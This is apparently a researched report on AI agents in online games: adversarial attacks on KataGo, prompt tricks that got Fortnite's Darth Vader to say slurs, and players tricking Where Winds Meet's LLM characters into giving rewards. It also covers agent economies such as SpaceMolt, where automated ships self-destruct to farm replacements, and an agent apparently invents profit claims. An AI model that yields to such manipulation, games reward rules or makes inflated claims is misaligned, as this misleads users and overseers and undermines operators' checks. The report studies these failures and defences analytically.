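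The number of games matters here, as it did in the formula for how quickly a crowd of players finds an exploit. In one measured run the agents played 132 million games in 34 hours, and at that rate 380 million games take about four days. But the formula treats every attempt as a separate guess, while these agents built on earlier discoveries. A seeker had no reason to take a box to a locked ramp until hiders had started locking ramps. Tests with agents that don't adapt to each other would probably miss such a trick.

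The conditions were ideal for the agents because failed attempts carried no penalty and no operator could ban them. An agent on a live server would leave strange behaviour in the logs long before it had played millions of games, but one with a private copy of the game could practise unseen and arrive with a finished exploit.

### Superhuman Go programs and their blind spot

KataGo, a free program, plays the board game Go far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could not see KataGo's internal parameters, but it could check what move an unchanging copy would play in any position, and it learned from thousands of games against that copy.

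The first adversary used less than 1% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. It got KataGo to end the game too early under the scoring rules for computer Go, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from ending games early, and the same adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Retraining the adversary produced a new attack. The adversary led the Go program KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until about a move before the capture. It lost 97% of games when searching 4,096 positions per move, far more than it needs to beat the best human players. It still lost 72% when searching ten million, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer.

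The adversary was bad at Go, and amateurs beat it easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. The results form a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a high average level of play is a poor guide to the worst case.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games, then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and won even after giving it nine free stones, normally an overwhelming advantage. Others repeated the attack against several more Go programs. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the fault. Even a large group of players can miss such a fault if they all play sensibly.

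KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with the ring attack under way. They later added more positions that online players had found. The original adversary almost stopped winning, but it began winning again after further training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, kept attacking newer versions and tried a stronger defence of their own, in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds.

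| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Variant of the ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | KataGo gives away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring around a small group | 65,536 | 42% |
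| After nine rounds | Long ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

The defences did help, since the early attacks stopped working and later ones often did worse against deeper searches. But attacking took less computing power than defending. The last attacker in the table used less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program. People find the variants of the ring much alike and about equally easy to defend against, but the program had to learn them almost one by one.

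Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, to test whether KataGo's design made it vulnerable to ring attacks. Their program lost to ring attacks too. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, because an agent that meets only opponents like itself may never learn that it judges some shapes badly. Wang and colleagues suggest training with a varied population, such as AlphaStar's league, which might make agents more robust but takes more computation. Finding faults may also be getting easier. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that searches for situations in which a trained agent plays badly, without first training an adversary.

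### Frozen agents and agents that keep learning

An agent is frozen if its trained parameters stay fixed while people use it. AlphaStar was frozen on the ladder, and so was the copy of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked. Opponents can study a frozen agent for as long as they need, and a strategy that beats it will keep working. Anyone with a copy can practise against it in private, as the Go attackers did. AlphaStar's anonymity gave it some protection, but a company that sells an agent to the public can't hide it in the same way.

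Suppose that people take an average of D days to find a weakness, and that the owner takes R days to repair it. The share of time during which the agent has a known weakness is

R/(D + R)

If attackers take 10 days to find an exploit and the owner takes 2 days to repair it, roughly the time OpenAI took to deal with Pajkatt's wand, the agent is exploitable 17% of the time. If the repair takes 30 days, the share is 75%, and for an agent that never changes it approaches 100%. The Go results suggest that attackers can find the next exploit faster after a repair, because they start from the old one and look for a variant. If they take only 2 days, an agent that is always repaired in 2 days is still exploitable half of the time.

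A frozen agent also cannot adapt to rule changes. Valve regularly alters *Dota 2*, and OpenAI changed its agent more than twenty times in ten months to keep up with new versions and its own redesigns. One update came eight days before the match against OG. Operators could therefore weaken a frozen agent with a routine patch, although bot owners have always rewritten their scripts after patches.

Most language models are frozen between releases, but an agent built on one can still adapt by keeping or sharing notes. The Gemini agents that finished *Minecraft*, for example, warned each other about mistakes. Notes can stop an agent from falling for the same trick twice, provided it recognises the trick. KataGo usually didn't detect the problem until it was about to lose the ring of stones.

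An agent that keeps learning from its opponents would make R much smaller, and an exploit developed against an old copy might no longer work. But opponents could also teach it a bad habit by losing on purpose until it relied on the habit, then exploit it when more was at stake. The agent might also forget old defences, as agents trained by pure self-play forgot how to beat their past versions.

Testing a learning agent is also harder, because the agent keeps changing after it passes the test. Even its builders can misread its behavior. In 2017, OpenAI's staff nearly withdrew a new version of their bot because it kept losing health at the start of a game. It had learned to bait copies of itself into attacking, and the problem went away with more self-play, once the copies learned to resist.

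An owner can combine the two approaches by letting a copy learn offline, trying every known exploit on it, and releasing it only if it passes. R is then at least as long as the tests take. Moufarek and Bolton list learning new skills without forgetting old ones among the abilities they hope to develop in *EVE Online*, where players have been deceiving each other for more than twenty years.

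## Language-model characters and helpers in live games since 2023

The companies that trained AlphaStar and Cicero tested their agents in existing games for a few months. Since 2023, game operators have offered language models to their own customers as characters, helpers and a selling point. Few of these systems can beat a human player, and players mostly test them by trying to persuade them to say or do something they shouldn't. The harm this does depends on whether the system can only speak or can also change the game.

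### Darth Vader in Fortnite

*Fortnite* is a shooting game in which teams land on an island and fight until one is left. On 16 May 2025 its operator, Epic Games, added Darth Vader, the villain of the *Star Wars* films, as a character players could talk to. According to Sabarwal's *You can now talk to Darth Vader in Fortnite*, a player had to find Vader at one of three spots on the map, defeat him and take his lightsaber. He then joined the player's team, whose members could press a button to speak to him.

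Epic Games' *This Will Be a Day Long Remembered* (2025) names the two AI models behind Fortnite's Darth Vader character. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote his replies, and a model from the speech company ElevenLabs spoke them in the voice of James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader and died in 2024. Jones's family had agreed to this. Vader could report on the squad, the approaching storm and nearby loot, but Epic described no way for players to earn items or points by talking to him.

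It isn't clear how many people talked to him. The Walt Disney Company, which owns *Star Wars*, spoke of "millions of players", but that was the audience it hoped to reach. Only the first team to recruit him could talk to him, so the feature may have had far fewer users than the game had players that day.

The update that added an AI-powered Darth Vader to Fortnite went live at 7:00 a.m. US Eastern time. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) reports that by 8:30 people were sharing a clip in which the streamer Loserfruit swore at Vader while demanding to know what he ate. Vader repeated the swear word and told her that such vulgarity did not become her. About 40 minutes later another player posted a clip of Vader using a homophobic slur, apparently after a question about British slang for cigarettes. Epic announced a fix at 11:19.

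Epic also said it had fixed the swearing within 30 minutes of it happening in the game, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. If so, the fix may already have been in place when the second clip appeared, and it didn't cover slurs. Insider Gaming's *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite* describes players repeatedly finding new ways around the filters as Epic patched the old ones.

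### Why the filters missed these replies

Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports that Epic had written instructions and filters to prevent this, and that someone who looked through the game's code found bans on sexual language, politics, comments about body image and much else. If a player brought up mental health, Vader advised them to see a professional.

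The clips got past these rules in different ways. In the first, the model quoted the player's word to scold her for it. In the second, the word had an innocent meaning that fitted the question. PC Gamer also saw signs that players could get Vader to say names that sound obscene only when read aloud. A text filter would probably pass such names.

Even without such tricks, a large audience brings out rare mistakes, as it does exploits. If one reply in 100,000 is offensive and a million players each get five replies on the first day, about 50 replies will be offensive, and a recording of just one could make the news. A test of 100,000 replies before the launch would have had a 37% chance of finding none. Epic can't remove a clip that spreads outside the game the way it could reverse a theft of gold.

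Advertising caused a milder problem. A player standing near an officially licensed Jeep agreed with Vader that it was uninspiring, and Vader replied that he saw "little purpose in it". A profanity filter would not catch this remark, though it might have bothered the company that licensed the Jeep more than a swear word would.

If a player kept trying to make Vader break the rules, the penalty was light. Vader left the squad, and the player couldn't recruit him again in that session. Players could also report what he said, and children under 13 needed a parent's permission to talk to him.

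Disney said that Epic stored neither audio nor transcripts of the conversations. This protects players, many of them children, but it also means that Epic couldn't search old conversations to count failures or find unreported ones. Epic gave up the complete logs that game operators usually have, so it had to rely on reports and on clips that players chose to publish. Those clips show which failures were possible but not how often they happened.

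### The actors' complaint

On 19 May, three days after the launch, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA filed an unfair labour practice charge against Llama Productions, an Epic subsidiary that had signed a contract with the union. SAG-AFTRA said it welcomed the right of actors and their estates to control digital copies of their voices, but it objected on behalf of the actors who used to imitate Vader in video games. It said Llama had replaced their work with AI without telling the union or negotiating terms. According to Newsday, the charge also accused the company of refusing to bargain in good faith. The law firm Proskauer likewise sees the dispute as about the process rather than the technology.

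The family's consent covered Jones's voice but did not resolve the loss of work for people who had imitated it. At the time, video game actors had been on strike for nearly a year, largely over AI, though Epic told Game File that the strike did not cover *Fortnite*.

Epic handled this differently the next year, when it gave voices to 36 of its own characters for use in games that other people build inside *Fortnite*. According to Epic Games' *Publish Islands with LLM Conversations Starting July 30* (2026), independent professional actors recorded performances for this purpose and agreed to let Epic train voice models on them. Epic said it would next approach the unions and the characters' original actors.

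### Characters that give out rewards

*Where Winds Meet*, a martial-arts game from the Chinese company Everstone Studio, gives some of its characters a little more power. About 190,000 people were playing it at once on Steam, the largest PC game store, when PC Gamer's *Wuxia MMO Where Winds Meet is full of AI chatbot NPCs* described these characters. An earlier Chinese game, *Justice Mobile*, also has characters that run on language models.

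When a player types or speaks to a character in *Where Winds Meet*, a language model writes the reply. The game also checks, without showing the player, whether the conversation has met some condition, such as solving the character's problem. If so, the character becomes a friend and sends presents through the in-game mail, so players with more friends receive more presents. All Things How describes the presents as minor items that slightly improve the abilities of the player's character. Deltia's Gaming's *Where Winds Meet* says they come weekly, while Mein-MMO's *How to Make Friends with Chai Bakun in Where Winds Meet* says they come at irregular intervals.

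Players soon found ways to skip the work, and Console PC Gaming's *Where Winds Meet players are literally confusing AI NPCs into giving rewards* describes two. In the "Solid Snake" method, named after a video game hero who often repeats what people tell him, the player repeats the character's words back as questions until the character is satisfied. In the other, the player writes an action in brackets, as in a play script, and the character accepts that it has happened. For example, a player asked to fetch medicine could type that they had handed it over.

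According to Spilled's *Players use Metal Gear Solid dialogue trick to farm rewards*, the model judges success by how the conversation goes, without checking whether the player has done the task. That explanation fits both tricks. The model sees only the text, and the player writes half of it. EVE's faction warfare exploit was similar, because players could produce the market prices that the game used to value their cargo.

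A persuasive sentence is also much easier to copy than most exploits. Habitat's doll traders had to walk across town for hours, and the EVE group needed capital and spare characters, but anyone can paste a line of text. GosuGamers' *Where Winds Meet players outsmart AI NPCs to easily get sidequest rewards* reports that the trick spread on Reddit within about a day.

A trick doesn't need to work every time either, because players can try again. The formula for how soon a crowd finds an exploit also applies here, with attempts in place of players. A line that works one time in five has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten tries, but only a 49% chance in three. An operator could slow players down by limiting how often they can restart a conversation, though players who failed without trying a trick would also have to wait.

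The tricks did little harm because the game limits what the characters can give. If a player can befriend 30 characters and each sends presents worth 50 coins a week, the player can get at most 1,500 coins a week. Cheating saves the time the tasks would take but doesn't raise that limit. Tricks could do more harm if a language model ran a shop and could negotiate prices. A player who talked it into selling a sword for 100 coins could resell the sword to other players for 1,000, make 900 coins, and repeat the trade all night, as Habitat's players did with dolls.

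Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026) introduced a tool that lets people who build games inside *Fortnite* create talking characters that can also trigger events. The language model fills in a fixed field, such as the status of a mission, and ordinary code reads the field and determines what happens. Since 30 July 2026, builders have been able to publish games with these characters to all players.

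In Epic's example, a character guarding a city opens the gates only to players who have reached a certain level and persuaded the guard that they are worthy. The server can check the level, so a beginner can't talk their way in. Players can still trick the guard, but this matters little if the worst result is that a player at the required level gets in without proving worthy. The same principle would have stopped the bracket trick, because the server can check whether a player has the medicine.

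Another game, *IF:CARGO*, puts a similar check between words and actions. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that players describe rules in ordinary language, a language model translates them into a limited set of commands, and the game's software checks each command before carrying it out. This can block commands the game doesn't allow, but it doesn't test whether the player deserved the result of an allowed command unless someone has written that test as well.

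One team at Epic wrote Vader's instructions, but Epic's tool now lets any builder write a character. Epic forbids characters that give medical or mental health advice, act as a romantic partner, or are designed to get around its filters, and it can ban builders who break these rules. But it also pays builders partly according to how much people play their games, and it shows them what share of players talk to their characters and how often. Builders can therefore see what keeps people talking, and a flirtatious character might be very effective at this.

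### Aura Guidance in EVE Online

EVE's operator uses a language model for a narrower purpose. In February 2026 it released Aura Guidance, an optional assistant that answers beginners' questions inside the game. Beginners could already ask other players in a chat channel called Rookie Help. According to EVE Online's *EVE Evolved: Aura Guidance* (2026), a team with a background in medical AI analysed 5.8 million messages players sent there between January and September 2025 and found 706,000 genuine questions.

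The most common question came up only 176 times, or 0.025% of the total, so a list of frequently asked questions would have helped few people. Many questions were follow-ups such as "What is that?" from players who had received correct answers full of unfamiliar terms.

The team built a bank of answers from the channel. Software picks out a question, checks that it is general enough to help others, and checks whether anyone answered it properly in the next ten messages. If so, it removes names and links and stores the question with its answer. The bank holds tens of thousands of these pairs, so fewer than one in seven of the channel's questions can have produced one.

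When a player asks Aura a question, the system finds the stored questions closest in meaning. A language model then writes a reply from the stored answers and facts about the player's situation, such as the ship they are flying and whether they have recently died. The model never receives the player's own words, which makes it much harder to manipulate with a cleverly worded request. Vader and the characters in *Where Winds Meet* lacked this protection. If no stored question is close enough, Aura sends the player to Rookie Help. The operator says this happens often.

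Aura still makes mistakes. It once invented a ship called the Albatross, presumably because a model that writes new sentences from old answers can add things those answers don't contain. The operator says it can review past conversations to catch such errors, which Epic couldn't do with Vader's conversations. The operator hasn't said how often the errors happen.

The answers may also be wrong. The software checks whether a question received a proper answer, which is easier than checking whether the answer was true. An answer that was correct in 2025 may be wrong after a rule change. EVE allows players to deceive each other, so two of them could stage a question in Rookie Help, with a plausible answer that sends beginners somewhere dangerous, for the software to collect. The operator describes the answer bank as vetted, and the volunteers who help run the channel would probably notice a crude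 attempt, but a subtle one would reach beginners under the operator's name.

Aura launched with a randomized experiment. When new players create their first character, the game gives half of them Aura and the rest the usual introduction. The operator compares how many in each group keep playing. It promised to shut Aura down if the feature made no difference, and said it would not judge Aura by how much players spent.

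Such a test needs many players. If a share p of new players normally stay, and the operator wants a good chance of detecting a change of d, each group needs roughly

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

If 20% of beginners normally stay for a month, an experiment needs about 1,000 players per group to detect a rise to 25%, and about 25,600 per group to detect a rise to 21%.

EVE's single universe also complicates the comparison, because players with and without Aura share the same Rookie Help channel. If Aura answers the easy questions, people in the channel have more time for players without Aura, who may then also stay longer, and the test would understate Aura's effect. Randomly choosing individuals works reasonably well for testing a private assistant but would work badly for a change to the economy, which affects everyone through prices.

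In August 2026, Moufarek and Bolton wrote that Aura had already delivered "real player value", but they gave no figures. Player retention is a poor measure of accuracy, because a beginner who gets a friendly wrong answer may keep playing. Aura is separate from the research on game-playing agents that Google DeepMind plans to start on an offline copy of EVE.

### Automatic play as a feature

In *무거웠던 MMORPG, AI 모드로 가벼워진다*, the journalist 곽 (2026) describes the "AI mode" that two Korean companies, Com2uS and Smilegate, are adding to their new online worlds, *Zeus* and *Eclipse: The Awakening*. It keeps a character hunting monsters after its owner has closed the game, which operators have spent years banning software for doing. In *Zeus* the character also buys its own supplies, uses its skills, and restarts by itself after server maintenance. In *Eclipse* players can set a schedule for it.

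Characters in many Korean mobile games already hunted automatically, but players had to check in regularly or fall behind their rivals. The companies want to relieve players of this. In a 2025 government survey, only 50.2% of Koreans played games, down 9.7 percentage points from a year earlier and the lowest figure since the survey began in 2015. Among 3,828 people who had stopped playing, 44% blamed a lack of time and 36% a loss of interest. These figures explain why the companies are offering the mode, but they don't show that former players will return for it.

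The label "AI" may also be an overstatement. Scripted bots have hunted, restocked and followed schedules for two decades, and nothing in the companies' plans requires a system that learns.

The rule against bots had always combined two objections, that automated play is unfair to people who don't use it, and that it floods the economy. Giving it to everyone answers only the first. Take a server where people play two hours a day and earn 50 gold an hour. If a share a of them switch to 24 hours of automatic hunting at the same pay, the total gold they collect rises by a factor of

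1 + 11a

If half of them switch, the game creates 6.5 times as much gold. The operator could cut hourly pay to keep the total where it was, with these results:

| Share using AI mode | Hourly pay that keeps total gold unchanged | Daily income with AI mode | Daily income without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | none use it | 100 |
| 10% | 23.8 | 571 | 48 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 185 | 15 |
| 100% | 4.2 | 100 | none left |

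The first players to use the mode gain a great deal. Once everyone uses it, each is back at 100 gold a day, but anyone who switches it off falls behind. Competition then depends more on tasks the mode doesn't do. In *Zeus* the owner can craft, improve equipment and trade while the character hunts, so people with time or money to spend on these will still get ahead.

The calculation exaggerates the effect on money if monsters are scarce, since characters can't kill more of them than the game creates. In that case the extra hours make the world more crowded. If 10,000 players each play two hours a day, an average of 833 characters are in the world at any time. If they all use AI mode, the world has to hold 10,000. Automated characters also use supplies around the clock, which drains money.

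An operator that runs the automation can control it more easily because it knows exactly which characters are automated, which it never knew with illicit bots. It can reduce those characters' hourly rewards or prevent them from collecting goods that they can sell. A company that sells supplies or upgrades may prefer not to impose these limits.

Permitted automatic hunting could help or hurt gold farmers. Bans made their accounts short-lived, but an account that hunts with the operator's permission would not be banned for hunting. A $10 account that earns $2 a day makes a profit only after five days, so farmers gain when accounts last longer. Farmers would also be harder to find, because detectors that look for repetitive play at all hours would now flag ordinary customers. But players whose own characters collect gold all night have less reason to buy any, which would lower the price farmers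 get. 곽 reports no measurements of prices or competition in either game.

### What players know and how they react

Epic told everyone that Vader was AI, and knowing it was part of the fun. Other operators have been less clear. PC Gamer's reporter could write only that some characters in *Where Winds Meet* "appear to be" chatbots. EVE's executive producer, Snorri Árnason, told players that Aura "is not generative AI", according to PC Gamer. But the operator's technical account describes a language model that writes Aura's replies and invented a ship, the Albatross, and EVE's Steam page lists Aura under AI-generated content. Árnason may have meant that Aura doesn't produce art or stories for the game. Players who took his statement literally would have had no reason to doubt that the ship existed in the game.

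Talking to a character used to be a good way to find out whether a person was behind it. Miranda (2026), in *Esta versión de World of Warcraft no tiene humanos*, describes a private *World of Warcraft* server where a hobbyist is the only human among 1,800 bots. Scripts make the bots fight, complete quests and advance in their professions, while a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek writes their chat, which at times sounds like hundreds of people talking. The scripts and the model aren't connected, so a bot can discuss a monster but can't agree to help kill it. The hobbyist needed only Notepad, a short program and cheap access to the model. Gold farmers could do the same, and players would then have to ask a suspected bot for help, rather than just talk to it, to unmask it.

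Many gaming companies add AI-controlled opponents to keep customers playing, according to INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing*, a summary of research that Adam Elmachtoub of Columbia University co-wrote. The researchers found that choosing human opponents more cleverly could keep as many people playing, or more, with fewer bots. The finding concerns how long people play and does not show how they would feel on learning that an opponent was a bot.

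Press reports also leave it unclear how players feel. De Meo's *Where Winds Meet AI Chatbot NPCs Are Unironically The Game’s Best Feature* praised the hilarious conversations, while PC Gamer's reporter wished for scripted ones. The 190,000 people playing at once came for the whole game, so that number doesn't show what they thought of its chatbots, and clips favour whatever is funny or shocking. Luo and colleagues find that researchers have good methods for measuring how well an AI plays a game with fixed limits, but that methods for evaluating systems that keep adapting to players in a running game are much less established.

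A game company could test disclosure by randomly assigning players to a human partner, an unlabelled AI partner, or the same AI partner with a label. The difference between the last two groups would show the effect of being told, and the difference between the first two would show the effect of how the AI behaves. AlphaStar's and Cicero's opponents faced unlabelled AIs, so those contests measured how well the agents played but not how people would have treated them if they had known they were playing an AI.

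## Persistent worlds as test sites for groups of AI agents, 2019 to 2026

AlphaStar, Cicero and *Fortnite*'s Darth Vader entered games that people were already playing. Since 2019, researchers and independent developers have also built worlds for AI agents alone, to watch a whole population adapt without upsetting paying customers. Google DeepMind plans to combine the two approaches in the *EVE* games, starting with a copy without human players.

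### From contests to populations

In *Neural MMO*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019) built a simple online world in which every player was a neural network. Agents appeared at the edge of a map and had to keep finding food and water to stay alive. After agents ate all the food on a forest square, the food had a 2.5% chance of growing back at each step, so they had to wait 40 steps on average or look elsewhere. They could also attack each other. Their only reward was one point for every step they survived.

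The researchers trained agents in worlds that held up to 16, 32, 64 or 128 of them at once. An agent lives longer among weak rivals, so comparing how long each group survived in its own world would have been misleading. The researchers instead put the agents from two worlds into one, as game companies do when they merge servers. The agents from the larger world always did better.

These worlds differed in variety as well as size, however. The largest contained eight separately trained networks and the smallest only one, so the extra skill could have come from having more rivals or more varied ones. Either way, agents from small worlds had learned habits that failed under stronger competition, even when the number of agents around them stayed about the same. Testing an AI agent alone, or among a few copies of itself, may be misleading in the same way.

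*The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023) describes a later version of Neural MMO with equipment, gold and trade, in which 128 agents in 16 teams shared each map. Agents could now trade with rivals who might attack them, but this was still a ranked contest.

In *Project Sid* (2024), the AI company Altera put between 10 and more than 1,000 language-model agents into *Minecraft* to study what kind of society they formed, rather than to rank them. The agents took on specialised roles, followed collective rules and changed them, and passed on culture and religion. But language models are trained on text about farmers, elections and missionaries, so the agents might have reproduced these behaviours even if their society had no need for them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that such agents can maintain a shared way of life than that they would invent one.

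### Simulated players

Game companies have a more practical use for such societies. An operator that changes a tax on its live server can't see what would have happened without the change, so a good simulation of its customers would be valuable.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Economic Simulation for Massively Multiplayer Online Games through Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, tried to simulate an online game's economy with the Chinese company NetEase. They used records of real players' payments and past behaviour in one of NetEase's games, among other data, to group players with similar habits. GPT-4 then described a typical member of each group, such as a "casual gamer" or a "spending enthusiast". Agents running on GPT-3.5 played these characters in a simplified economy, where they could gather materials, buy currency with real money, bid at auction and haggle in private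 messages.

The five kinds of agent scored between 3.75 and 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 5 for acting in line with their descriptions. GPT-4 gave the scores, and three people who checked a fifth of them agreed with it 95% of the time. The scores show that the agents mostly stayed in character. Showing that they behaved like the players behind the descriptions would require comparing their actions with what those players did next.

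The researchers also ran 30 agents together for 200 steps. Auction prices rose when buy orders outnumbered sell orders. The correlation was 0.67, which means the imbalance accounted for about 45% of the variation in price. When resources were scarce, agents spent more real money and the gap between strong and weak players widened. These patterns agree with economic theory, but the results of almost any working auction would too. To check whether the simulation is reliable, an operator could build the agents from older records, simulate the most recent months and compare the simulated prices with the real ones.

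### SpaceMolt's economy

*SpaceMolt* is an online space game that only AI agents can play. People connect their agents and watch. According to SpaceMolt's *Eighteen Days in the Cosmos* (2026), the game opened on 31 January 2026, and AI wrote about 98% of its code under the developers' direction.

At first, agents could sell ore to computer-run stations at fixed prices or trade directly with each other. Hardly any traded directly, because both agents had to be at the same station at the same time. SpaceMolt's *We Built an Economy in Six Days* (2026) describes how the developers opened an exchange on 13 February, where players could offer to buy or sell at any price. Few used it, since nobody needed much. The developers then gave every station a manager, a simple program with a million credits (the game's currency) and instructions to keep the station's factories running.

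The managers worked out what their factories needed and bid generously for it. But no player could yet make some of these goods, such as quantum-stabilized alloy. Within a day, the managers had tied up 80% of every station's assets in offers that nobody could accept, leaving little to buy the ore that players were mining. The developers changed the program so that a manager halves any offer that stays unfilled for too long, and money was moving again within hours.

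The station managers were scripts, so the fault lay with their designers, as it did when *Ultima Online*'s shops ran out of cash. The failure still matters for worlds full of AI agents. The agents were sensibly mining ore and trying to sell it, but the market stalled because the largest buyers couldn't learn.

The developers kept intervening in the economy, which they describe as self-regulating. They had programs buy common ores at fixed prices, and one of their agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude, offered to buy ore at low prices at every major station so that miners could always sell. After some days, other buyers were paying enough that miners no longer needed its offers. The developers later added new recipes and more ore to bring down the price of energy crystals.

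### How fast the credits grew

On 19 February, the game had 2,304 registered players and 179.9 million credits. A month later, according to SpaceMolt's *We Have 700 AI Agents Playing a Game We Don't Really Understand* (2026), it had over 3,400 players and more than 700 million credits. The developers also gave the share held by the richest tenth of players, from which the last two columns follow:

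| Date | Credits | Registered players | Credits per player | Share held by the richest 10% | Average among the richest 10% | Average among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February 2026 | 179.9 million | 2,304 | 78,000 | about 90% | 703,000 | 8,700 |
| 20 March 2026 | 700 million | 3,400 | 206,000 | 83% | 1.7 million | 39,000 |

The stock of credits grew by about 4.8% a day, doubling roughly every 15 days. By comparison, *EVE Online*'s money supply grew by 5.5% in the whole of November 2025. Fast growth is normal in a new game, which starts with almost no money, and prices did not necessarily rise at the same rate.

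The February figure may not be reliable. A day earlier, the developers had counted 28.8 million credits and 1,663 players. If both counts were right, the money grew sixfold overnight and 641 players joined, compared with a previous one-day record of 394. The number of completed trades also jumped from about 31,000 to 170,000. The developers probably changed what they counted. The later figure includes credits in storage and in unfilled orders, and the earlier one may not. If the March figure uses another definition, the growth from 78,000 to 206,000 credits per player is wrong too.

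The averages also count every account as a separate player, although the developers acknowledge that many accounts belong to the same people. A person with 100 poor accounts could be rich, so the table doesn't show how evenly wealth is spread among owners.

### A failed monopoly and a fleet that destroyed itself

The developers generated the March post with Claude Opus 4.6. The main totals come directly from the game's data, but the stories come from chat logs, forum posts and automated daily summaries, and the developers warn that some details may be wrong. The agents' own claims are also unreliable. One faction leader recruited members by promising 314,000 credits an hour, a figure the developers think it made up.

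In one of these stories, a faction called NZOA stockpiled more than 17,000 units of copper and tried to monopolise it. Its leader then went offline for 25 days, more than half the game's life so far. Another agent took over but couldn't hold the operation together, and it collapsed. It isn't clear that the plan would have worked anyway. The whole economy had contained about 7 million items of all kinds a month earlier, and the developers don't estimate how much of the copper NZOA held. The cartel condition that explains why *EVE*'s technetium pact lasted assumes that members stay around to punish cheats, which an agent can't do if its owner switches it off.

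Another agent did get a monopoly, without needing anyone's cooperation. It was the only one to complete a series of quests that required rare materials from all five of the game's empires, which made it the sole supplier of dark matter and the third-richest player. Other agents had helped by putting every rare material they found up for sale, even when keeping it might have been more profitable.

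The clearest exploit came from the Kurarin fleet, more than 100 automated mining and trading ships that belonged to one player. After several days of work, dozens of them blew themselves up in waves at one location to collect the free replacement equipment that the game gave destroyed players. When the developers removed this reward, the player had the ships kill each other to gain combat experience. The Goonswarm group in *EVE* had also killed their own characters for a reward meant for enemies. It isn't clear whether a person or a model thought of either scheme in *SpaceMolt*, so the case is weaker evidence about AI than about owners with many cheap accounts.

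It has become common for one person to control many agents or ships. SpaceMolt's *Dispatches from the Void* describes a player called Brocktree who runs about 200 agents through one central bot, and a developer who had a single session of Claude Opus 5.5 write the code for a fleet of 154 ships and run it. If all of Brocktree's agents were online together in March, when about 700 accounts were usually online, one person would have controlled more than a quarter of them. Observers who see several factions cooperate need to know who owns them before concluding that strangers have learned to work together.

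Agents with different owners can be less independent than they look. A group of agents founded a cult around a mysterious signal at about the same time as, or perhaps before, the developers used Claude to write a quest with the same theme. The developers think Claude, which also ran the agent that founded the cult, came up with the same story twice. Two agents that run on the same model could arrive at the same price for the same reason.

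### What agents can now do in a shared world

The October 2026 *Minecraft* run gives a better idea of current ability, because its researchers recorded every program and message. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports 605 deaths in just over 27 hours, so each of the four agents died about once every 11 minutes on average.

The agents learned from some mistakes within minutes. Nineteen minutes into the run, one warned the others about a fault in the software that controlled their characters, and its fix later appeared in 655 programs written by all four. When one agent reported bringing back a rare material a second after burning to death, a teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. But the team took about 21 hours to work out that crystals were healing the final monster, a dragon, although Gemini's training had already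 given it extensive knowledge of *Minecraft*.

At one point the dragon got stuck, and all four agents jumped to their deaths so that the game would reset it. Human players also use this jump as a shortcut. Neither the Observer, a fifth agent that watched for cheating, nor the researchers who reviewed a sample of the logs reported any. The Kurarin ships also destroyed themselves to get something from the game, but their developers called it an exploit. The two acts look the same in a log, so an overseer has to know what the designers intended to allow.

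The *Minecraft* run was the researchers' first attempt, on the easy setting, so it doesn't show how often such a team would succeed. The agents received exact information about their surroundings, including blocks hidden behind rock. They were also instructed to pursue the goal without exploiting flaws, and a customer's agent may have no such instruction.

Agents do less well against expert-written programs. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), each model had an hour to write a program that plays *StarCraft: Brood War*. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, won only 7% of its games against three of the strongest human-written programs. However, an hour is short, and models that practised more against strong opponents scored higher.

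*ASIWorld* (2026) put 14 AI agents into a single new world for seven hours. The agents ran on the same software with different settings or models, so the test compared the models more than the tools around them. *Neural MMO* found that an agent's result in a shared world also depends on what its neighbours do, so a reliable ranking would need many such runs with different neighbours.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

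The four *Minecraft* agents had one owner and one goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each work for a different person but all need the same limited resource. It tested up to five recent models in 77 scenarios. In one setting, researchers' agents shared an overnight computing budget. In another, patients' agents tried to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic.

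For each scenario, they compared a team of separate agents with one agent, the coordinator, that received everybody's requests. The team's members could send each other messages. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

| Setting | Measure | Separate agents | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Queue of software fixes before a deadline | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
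| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 71% | 84% |

In the remaining setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one person had a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents.

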